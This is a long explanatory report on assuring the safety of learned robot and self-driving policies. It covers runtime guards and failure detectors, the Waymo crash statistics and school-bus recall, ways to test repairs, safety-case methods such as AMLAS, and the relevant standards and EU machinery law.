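F-16 fighters carry a guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system needed no information about why the student had stopped flying. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

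Its designers put preventing collisions third in their list of requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had good reason, because one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when pilots would welcome an intervention, researchers in a 1995 study asked them to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then required the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery. A factory manager whose robot arm keeps stopping for no reason may also be tempted to disable its guard.

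### Detecting failures without a written rule

A distance rule does not cover a dropped part or a missed grasp. Some researchers therefore train a second network to recognise when a policy is failing. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that converts activations from the last layer of a vision-language-action model into a failure score at each step. The detector learns from successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, each labelled only with its outcome and not the moment of failure.

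They then tested the detector in simulation on tasks it had not trained on. The better of two versions had a 78% chance of scoring a failed attempt higher than a successful one, compared with 74% for the best older method. On familiar tasks, the figures were 82% and 81%. The detector added less than a millisecond to each step. In examples on a real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, which would be too late to protect a hand in the slot.

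Other detectors need no examples of failure. Agia developed monitors that look for inconsistent behaviour and for a lack of progress in the task. (Monitors that compare a policy's stated reasons with its planned path are another option.)

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a policy with different random seeds and tested whether disagreement among them could serve as an alarm. Disagreement was hardly better than guessing at identifying unsafe moments, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. Five copies of the tray-loading policy might likewise all ignore a bare hand.

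### Setting an alarm threshold from past runs

A failure score is useful only with a threshold for raising the alarm. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set one with a known error rate. Suppose engineers record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

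SAFE uses a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run, with the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, but not the share of failures that the detector misses.

Even a 5% limit on false alarms may be too high for a factory, since at 1,000 cycles a day that rate means about 50 unnecessary stops. To guarantee an average of no more than one a day, the engineers would need at least 999 successful runs, and with exactly 999 they would have to set the threshold at the highest score among them. A higher threshold also makes the detector miss more failures.

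Engineers could guarantee a low miss rate by calibrating on failures instead. With 99 recorded failures, they could set the threshold at the lowest score, and a new failure from the same conditions would then have at most a 1% chance of scoring lower. But nobody has 99 recordings of the arm striking a worker, and collisions staged with a dummy might produce different scores. The 1% would also be an average over all failures, so the detector could miss every failure involving a bare hand if such failures were rare enough.

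Both guarantees require the calibration runs and the later runs to come from the same pool. Wan and colleagues point out that SAFE's guarantee can fail on new tasks because its developers calibrated it on familiar ones. The detector therefore has the same weakness as the policy's own tests. New lamps might raise every score and cause many false alarms. A bare hand near the slot might cause no alarm if the policy's activations are the same as in an ordinary cycle.

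### Returning a policy to situations it can handle

Two studies from May 2026 described methods meant to correct the robot's movements rather than only raise an alarm. Both methods estimate a "safe set" of situations in which a policy learned from demonstrations tends to succeed, then steer the robot back when it is about to leave that set.

Ahmed and Begum scored each moment by whether the robot's camera could see the target, whether the view resembled the demonstrations, and whether a good grasp was within reach. They built a visual simulation of the workspace from 100 photographs and used it to run about 500 disturbed rollouts per task, about 40% of which failed. They trained a network on these rollouts to predict the lowest score the policy would reach later in the run. If the prediction fell below zero, the system adjusted the proposed action in small steps until the prediction was positive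 again.

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, used only the first two criteria, visibility and familiarity, and tested two kinds of policy on a candy-sorting task. The results on real robots were:

| Study | Task | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Begum | Picking up a candy | 25% | 100% |
| Ahmed and Begum | Moving an object to a bowl | 20% | 100% |
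| Ahmed and colleagues | Sorting candies | 50–70% | 82–87% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | The same, with new starting positions, distracting objects or both | 42–58% | 79–84% |

These are large improvements, and they required no retraining of the policies. The perfect scores come from 50 runs per task, too few to rule out a failure rate of 5.8%, and they apply only when objects are within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. One of the baseline figures must also be approximate, since 25% of 50 is not a whole number. In 8% of the grasp failures on the real robot, the simulation had predicted success.

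*TAIL-Safe* also gives two figures for how far ahead the system detects a failure, 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 in another. The tray-loading arm takes 300 milliseconds to stop, so only the first would leave enough time.

In both studies, "safe" means that the policy is likely to complete its task. The "execution guarantee" in the candy-sorting study is only that the policy will match its best observed success rate, and the robot still failed in at least 13% of runs. The method also assumes that nothing hides the target unless it did so in the demonstrations, but a worker's hand in the slot could hide it. Neither study tested whether the robot would avoid a person. Recovery systems like these could make the arm fail less often, but another part of the system would have to protect the worker.

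### Sensing people

Bloomfield and Rushby consider perception the hardest part of the problem. A conventional scanner can measure the distance to whatever is in front of it, but it may not be able to tell a hand from a tray. If it stops the arm for both, the arm cannot load trays. A network that recognises hands would allow the arm to work, but nobody knows how to assure it to the same standard as the scanner.

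A guard that shares the policy's perception may also share its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had no better prediction. Developers now combine sensor data in better ways, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to provide assurance for the results.

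Separate sensors and software help, but by an uncertain amount. If two systems each fail to detect one hand in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same hand only once in 100 million. There is little reason to expect independence, because some scenes are hard for every system, and testing cannot establish it.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations. A learned safety system could recognise a hand early and slow the arm gently, while a conventional scanner with a simple rule would stop the arm as a last resort, even if the learned system missed the hand. If the learned system usually works, the scanner rarely has to act, and the factory can tolerate its abrupt stops. They also suggest different guards for different conditions. For example, a pressure-sensitive floor mat could let the arm run at full speed when nobody is standing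 beside it.

Guards also protect only against the hazards their designers wrote down. A rule about distance and speed does not cover a sharp part that the arm leaves sticking out of a tray. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. They also describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included an event like this.

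### Robots with no safe stop

The fallback controller needs a safe state to bring the robot to. For the tray-loading arm, that is usually standing still with the brakes on. But if the arm has trapped a hand against the machine, stopping keeps the hand trapped, so the arm should back away instead. The guard therefore has to distinguish the two cases, perhaps with a force sensor.

A car can stop almost anywhere, but stopping in a live traffic lane may cause a collision or block an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. A better fallback would drive the car to the side of the road, but it would need to perceive lanes, traffic and pedestrians on the way. Assuring this fallback would therefore involve much of the difficulty of assuring the original system.

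The safe state can involve motion. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fixed-wing aeroplane can circle in clear airspace and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. These work as fallbacks because engineers can predict the motion well and know that nothing is in the way.

A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, so after a slip or push its fallback controller has to keep it balanced or lower it to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues list two-legged walking among the existing uses of guards, so this is possible from some states. But once the robot has tilted too far, neither taking a step nor braking its joints can stop the fall. A robot 1.7 metres tall could then hit anyone within about that distance. Until standards for such robots define a safe response, the surest protection is to keep people out of its reach.

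## Watching the system in service and repairing it

Even behind a good guard, the tray-loading arm will meet situations that nobody tested. Someone has to notice when it handles them badly, decide whether it may keep working, and check that any repair succeeded. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to do all of this in public. Its driving software combines learned components with other parts, and the company does not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the cars' safety comes from learned policies and how much from conventional checks, maps or remote staff. This makes the case only partial evidence on whether to trust a learned policy, but it does show what hundreds of millions of miles in service can establish and what can still go unnoticed.

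### What 271 million miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
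|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be chance, so the main question is whether the human benchmark is fair. To build that benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

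About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but counting crashes per mile would make it look twice as bad.

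The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) handled unreported crashes differently. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers report only some crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

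That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower.

The method depends on the researchers' judgment, and Waymo supplied the mileage figures. The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where its cars had only two such crashes. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

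In San Francisco, Waymo's study used a human-driver benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's used 1.27. Part of the gap is probably because Waymo corrected for unreported crashes and gave more weight to the districts its cars serve, whereas the institute made no such correction and averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer on the institute's.

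### What the averages leave out

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts question how far the results extend, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. They add that a system with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

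The number of accidents can also rise while the accident rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles has been falling.

Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had one, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of RAND's 275 million. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries and plans to report deaths separately once it has enough miles.

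The figures also pool all the software versions Waymo has used, because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. They are strong evidence about the fleet as Waymo has run it, with remote staff and restrictions on where the cars may go. Templeton's case for accepting a system with a lower accident rate, even if nobody can explain it, applies well to those conditions. The figures are much weaker evidence about the next version, or about situations that rarely lead to a crash.

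### The school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Atlanta's public schools counted six cases between May and November 2025 in which a Waymo car drove past such a bus, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district counted 19 after the school year began. In one of them, a student was still in the road, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports. Nobody was injured in these cases.

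The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's cars on 17 October 2025 after a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about 2 million a week, so NHTSA thought earlier cases were very likely.

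Waymo gave an explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the system sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. This cannot explain any of the Atlanta cases from before 20 August.

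Waymo's engineers developed a fix in October, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. The company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and by 1 December the district had issued its 20th citation. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the fix, so the recall didn't take any off the road.

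More violations followed. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

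On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked. NHTSA (2026) found that most of the incidents reported in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the new software. It has not yet identified the causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

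Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation is cited only if someone records it. An assessor would also need to know how often the cars met a bus with its signals on. Three hundred such encounters without a violation would rule out a failure rate above 1%, and 3,000 would rule out a rate above 0.1%.

Miles driven are a poor substitute for that count. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to the behaviour. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so the rate per mile makes the problem look rare.

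### Which events to record

According to Waymo, the behaviour behind the recall caused no collisions, so it added nothing to the company's crash figures. A factory that recorded only injuries would likewise learn nothing from a cycle in which the arm entered the slot beside a bare hand and happened to miss it. It should also record:

- every hand that enters the slot, whether it wears a glove, and how close the arm comes to it;
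- every time the guard slows or stops the arm, including unnecessary stops;
- every question the system sends to a person, and the answer;
- the policy version, speed, trays and lighting at the time.

Some of this record has to come from equipment other than the policy's cameras and software, because a policy that fails to detect a bare hand cannot log one. Cameras on Austin's buses filmed passing cars, and the federal investigation began with a media report. The factory could mount a separate camera above the slot and have someone review a random sample of cycles.

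The format of the records matters too. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 federal records described only 977 incidents, because companies often reported the same incident several times. They recommend that reports state whether a person or the automation was in control just before impact, and distinguish remote driving from remote advice. They also want companies to report their mileage by month and location.

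### When to restrict the system

The factory should decide before service begins which events will stop or restrict the arm, because afterwards every restriction reduces production. For rare injuries, a single event may be enough reason to act. If the arm strikes or traps the worker at most once in a million cycles, as claimed, the chance that it does so in the first 50,000 cycles, or seven weeks, is at most about 5%. An injury in that period would therefore be strong evidence against the claimed rate.

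Tracking close calls can reveal a problem before the arm touches anyone. Suppose the safety argument sets a limit of one entry into the slot while a hand is there per 10,000 cycles, or about three a month. If the arm meets that limit, the chance of seven or more such entries in a month is only about 3%. Seven in a month should therefore trigger a restriction, even if the arm has touched nobody.

A fleet needs lower thresholds because every copy runs the same software. A mistake by one robotaxi is therefore stronger evidence about the other cars with that software than one human driver's mistake is about other drivers. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

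A system can be restricted without being shut down. Austin's schools, for example, asked Waymo for a pause only from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Asked about the investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. That record is relevant because some passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. But it averages over all driving, so it does not show how Waymo's cars behave around a stopped bus.

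Waymo restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents, then began installing a fix on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. The company says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

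The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Its favourable crash record is not enough evidence, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

### How to test a repair

Waymo's report on the school-bus recall states that validation of the fix succeeded, but does not describe the tests. For the arm, suppose the policy has ignored a bare hand and the maker has retrained it. The assessor could proceed as follows:

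1. Recreate the failure with the old version, using a dummy hand. If the old version now waits, the test has not captured the problem.
2. Run the new version in the same situation, then change the hand's colour, speed and timing. A policy can learn the one case that went wrong without learning to respond to hands in general.
3. Repeat the earlier tests of everything else. By Waymo's account, a change in how its software predicted other vehicles' movements altered what the cars did at school buses.
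4. Install the new version on a few arms and run the old one on others at the same time, with the guard's limits tightened on both. This prevents a change of season or work schedule from looking like the effect of the repair.
5. Lift the restriction only after enough clean encounters with the situation that caused it.

The last step can take a long time. To show that the new version ignores at most one bare hand in 1,000, the assessor needs about 3,000 bare-hand reaches without a failure. The worker reaches in bare-handed about ten times a day, so collecting that many during normal work would take about 300 days. Staged trials with a dummy hand would be much faster.

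The tests should also include any people the system relies on. Testing the driving software alone would not reveal how often remote assistants give wrong answers. Suppose a car asks for help at one bus in ten, and assistants wrongly say that the signals are off one time in 100. If the car always follows the answer, it will pass one bus in 1,000, however well its software otherwise works. Wrongly saying that the signals are on causes a short delay, but wrongly saying that they are off can endanger a child, so a company could require two people to agree that they are off before the car moves.

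### How much old evidence survives a change

By the time of a repair, the old version may have run for years. To calculate how much that record supports confidence in the new version, Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The assessor states a confidence θ that the old version met its engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε, and a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one.

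The least favourable prior then divides the probability among three cases:

- Both versions only just meet the goal. This has probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions just miss the claim p that the tests have to support. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version was almost perfect, but the new one just misses the claim. This has probability 1 − φ.

Suppose the old version has run m clean cycles and the new one n. Multiplying the probability of each case by the chance that it would produce this record gives

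G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m+n)

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(m+n)

C = (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ

and the confidence that the new version meets the claim is G / (G + B + C). The old cycles make B smaller but leave C unchanged, because an almost perfect old version would have produced a clean record anyway. Only clean cycles with the new version can reduce C. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the method gives no confidence in the new version, however long the tests run.

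For the arm, take the earlier example with a θ of 0.9, in which the old version reached 95% confidence after 0.83 million clean cycles. After exactly that many, the new version needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | New clean cycles | Time for one arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 0.99 | 0.24 million | 8 months |
| 0.95 | 0.91 million | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.2 million | 6 years |

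A doubt of one in 100 therefore adds eight months of testing. In Zhao and colleagues' driving example, after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new one needs no further miles if φ is 1, about 19 million if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million if φ is 0.8. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged system to a new city. φ is then the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the system.

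The new version can need more testing than the old one did, even with the old record to help, because the assessor was 90% confident from the start that the old version met its goal but has said only that the new one is probably no worse. If separate evidence justified the same 90% confidence in the new version, starting afresh would take 0.83 million cycles, fewer than in the last two rows.

A longer record of clean cycles from the old version can even increase the testing required of the new one. After a very large number of clean cycles, the old version was probably almost perfect, and under the least favourable prior, the case where the old version is almost perfect is also the case where the new one is bad.

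A φ of 0.99 for a retrained policy would need strong support from new tests, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation. Cowling's results show how much even a new random seed can matter. When an engineer changes one line in a handwritten rule, by contrast, colleagues can often trace which situations the change affects.

By 2021, safety specialists had warned that mileage from earlier versions of a system may not count as evidence for a new version when the components are learned. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. The template for systems that change over time requires separate arguments that the agreed change is adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly.

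Retraining undermines evidence about a conventional guard less than evidence about the learned policy, but Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the policy also changes which failures the guard has to catch. A retrained robot arm might need the guard in positions where the scanner's view is blocked, so the assessor has to check both where and how often the new version needs the guard.

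## Writing and judging the safety case

By this stage the assessor has trial counts, perturbation tests, a braking calculation and a plan for watching the arm in service. A safety case is the written argument that connects this evidence to the claim that the arm is safe enough to use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* defines it as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for one application in one environment.

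### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, for example through test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. "The arm stops within 0.3 seconds" is a claim, and 500 measured stops are evidence for it. The argument has to explain why those stops represent the ones that will occur in the factory. A missing argument is easy to overlook because measurements look convincing without one.

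"The arm is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support directly, so the author divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Bloomfield and colleagues add that every division needs a side claim to justify it. If a case divides injuries into strikes and trapped hands, for example, the side claim is that the arm cannot seriously injure anyone in another way. The case should label any claim that the author asserts without justification as an assumption.

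The author also records reasons for doubt, known as defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a video of the arm entering the slot beside a bare hand. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that every hand in the trials wore a blue glove. More trials could resolve the doubt about gloves, but the video means the maker has to change the arm or narrow the claim.

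Bloomfield and colleagues expect a safety case to gain claims and evidence as its author answers doubts about it. Researchers are still working out how to calculate the remaining confidence, so someone often has to judge whether the doubts that are left matter.

People writing older safety cases could deduce much of a system's behaviour from its design. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a trained network can do only after training it. A safety case for a learned policy therefore depends more on experiments and statistics, and each experiment needs an argument about how far its result generalises.

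### A case for the tray-loading arm

The main claim could be that the arm strikes the worker beside it or traps a hand in at most one cycle in a million. This claim would apply when version 1 of the policy loads the listed trays at up to half a metre a second, with its guard on, one trained worker beside the arm and the hall's usual lamps lit. The argument divides the allowed rate between the policy and the guard.

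| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and trapped hands are the only serious hazards | A hazard analysis, reviewed by people who do the job | Nobody may have thought of a sharp part sticking out of a tray |
| The policy makes a dangerous error in at most one cycle in 100 | 300 clean cycles under factory conditions with a dummy hand, and a search for rare failures in simulation | Failures may cluster, and the policy may treat a dummy hand differently |
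| The guard misses at most one dangerous error in 10,000 | The braking calculation, measured stopping times, a proof of the switching rule and staged emergencies | The scanner may not distinguish a hand from a tray |
| Conditions that defeat the policy do not also defeat the guard | Separate sensors, and tests of both in glare and low sun | Some shared weakness may remain untested |
| The factory stays within the stated conditions | A separate camera, logs, and limits that trigger a restriction | Workers' habits may change between reviews |
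| The evidence applies to the installed version | Version records, and repeated tests after any change | Retraining may alter behaviour that nobody retested |
| The policy waits because it detects a hand, and will do so in untested conditions | Perturbation tests and interventions on the network's activations | Nobody has a rationale that extends these results |

The claim about why the policy waits remains unsupported because the tests and interventions cover only the scenes someone tried. The author should mark it as unsupported and make sure no other claim depends on it.

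The other claims are sometimes enough to make the safety case on their own. Suppose the policy responds only to blue gloves and ignores every bare hand. The worker reaches in bare-handed ten times a day, and in the worst case each reach would cause an injury unless the guard acted. A guard that misses one in 10,000 reaches would then allow one injury every 1,000 days, which is the claimed limit.

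Now suppose the worker reaches in 100 times a day in total and stops wearing gloves. The guard then has to catch 100 errors a day, and the expected rate rises to one injury every 100 days, although nobody has changed the arm. A sound rationale showing that the policy responds to hands would have covered this change. Without such a rationale, the factory can enforce the wearing of gloves, or it can count bare-handed reaches and stop the arm when they become more common. The maker could also assume that the policy never waits, and fit a guard that misses only one error in 100,000.

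### York's method for learned components

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, sets out how to build such a case for one learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the learned part of a car's emergency brake and reports that the AMLAS process results in 34 items of safety evidence.

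Much of the early work is turning a safety requirement into something engineers can measure. In one of the guidance's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the network, this means that the box it draws around each pedestrian can be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To check completeness, the team lists the ways in which situations can vary and looks for missing combinations. For example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. According to the guidance, most practical datasets will have gaps, which is allowed, but the team must identify them and explain why they are acceptable. For the arm, this exercise would have revealed that no recording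 showed a bare hand, but only if the team had listed gloves as one of the things that can vary.

AMLAS also requires the team to hide the verification data from the developers, so that the developers cannot train the network on the particular failures in it. Unlike the developers, the people who collect this data aim to find realistic situations that break the model.

The method covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. It focuses on supervised learning from a fixed dataset, but an assessor of the arm's policy also needs evidence from whole rollouts.

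*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn by trial and error. It replaces AMLAS's three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and an independent team writes the verification plan. Engineers judge sequences of actions instead of single ones, because a safe action is hard to define in isolation.

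In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its goal before its energy runs out. Another requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". They presumably mean that the vehicle may collide in at most one mission in ten, but the sentence could also mean that it need avoid the obstacle in only one mission in ten. A safety case needs wording that rules out the second reading.

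*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. A team could therefore complete all six stages without explaining why the policy works. In related guidance, the University of York acknowledges that learned models can be hard to analyse because they lack explainability.

### A safety case for a driving model that takes instructions

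SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that drives a car in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo built around the risk that a passenger will tell the car to do something dangerous, a hazard most self-driving systems don't have. For example, the car might obey an instruction to reverse without checking whether a pedestrian is behind it.

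Their hazard analysis lists five functions, including correctly processing camera information, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. It also lists nine driving situations, such as waiting at an intersection, overtaking and reversing. The researchers worked out what would happen in each situation if a function failed, then rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They added "safe events", the expected outcomes of obeying safe instructions, because a car that refused every instruction could not do its job.

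The main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The claims beneath it include that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The researchers divide each of these two claims by driving situation, and they published the divisions as patterns that other developers can fill in for their own systems. For each lowest-level claim, their procedure searches the system's documentation for supporting evidence.

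The case states as its conditions that SimLingo runs in the simulator with a camera as its sensor, and that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The case therefore supports no claim about real roads. "Properly" and "sufficiently safe" also need to be defined with failure rates before anyone can test them.

Yu and colleagues leave several safety objectives for later work, including ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicts between what the system perceives and what it is told, uncertainty, and explainability. Leaving out ambiguous or hostile instructions is a serious gap in a safety case about the dangers of instructions. They also point out that whether an instruction is safe depends on the context, so someone has to label each one safe or dangerous for a given situation. For example, "overtake" may be harmless on an empty road but deadly when a lorry is approaching.

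SimLingo is also designed to comment on the driving situation. The researchers expect such explanations to help passengers understand the car and feel safer. An assessor would need to test whether the comments influence the driving before accepting them as its causes.

### What standards ask of vehicle makers

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, including self-driving cars. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of an approach that sets high-level objectives and expects a structured safety case, but does not prescribe exactly how to meet them. The maker mainly has to provide an argument and choose evidence to support it. That evidence could include an explanation of the policy's behaviour, but it could also include test results or a guard.

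ISO/PAS 8800, which concerns AI in road vehicles, mainly requires developers to follow a process. Nolte and colleagues report that this process includes monitoring the AI's performance throughout the system's life. The document defines an AI model as one that draws inferences or makes predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which covers every learned policy. Developers must trace safety requirements from the whole vehicle down to the AI component, but Nolte and colleagues find no specific method in the document for doing so. A maker could follow the process and still struggle to show that a network's error rate on images is low enough to keep pedestrians safe.

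### What European law asks of machine makers

From 20 January 2027, factory robots in the European Union fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The maker must assess the risks, eliminate or reduce them, and document how. The documents must include test results and any explanations needed to understand how the machine operates. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the documents must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limitations, data, development and testing.

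Authorities can request the source code or programming logic of safety software when they need it to check compliance. But a neural network's code would not show why the robot's movements are safe.

The regulation's rules on ergonomics come closest to requiring an explanation of behaviour. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". The text does not require the maker to show that the stated reason is the cause, so a screen that displays "waiting because a hand is near the slot" might satisfy this wording even if the arm is waiting because of a blue glove.

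The rules on control systems offer the worker more protection. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. A conventional guard can help a maker meet both rules even if nobody can explain the policy. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must also allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year.

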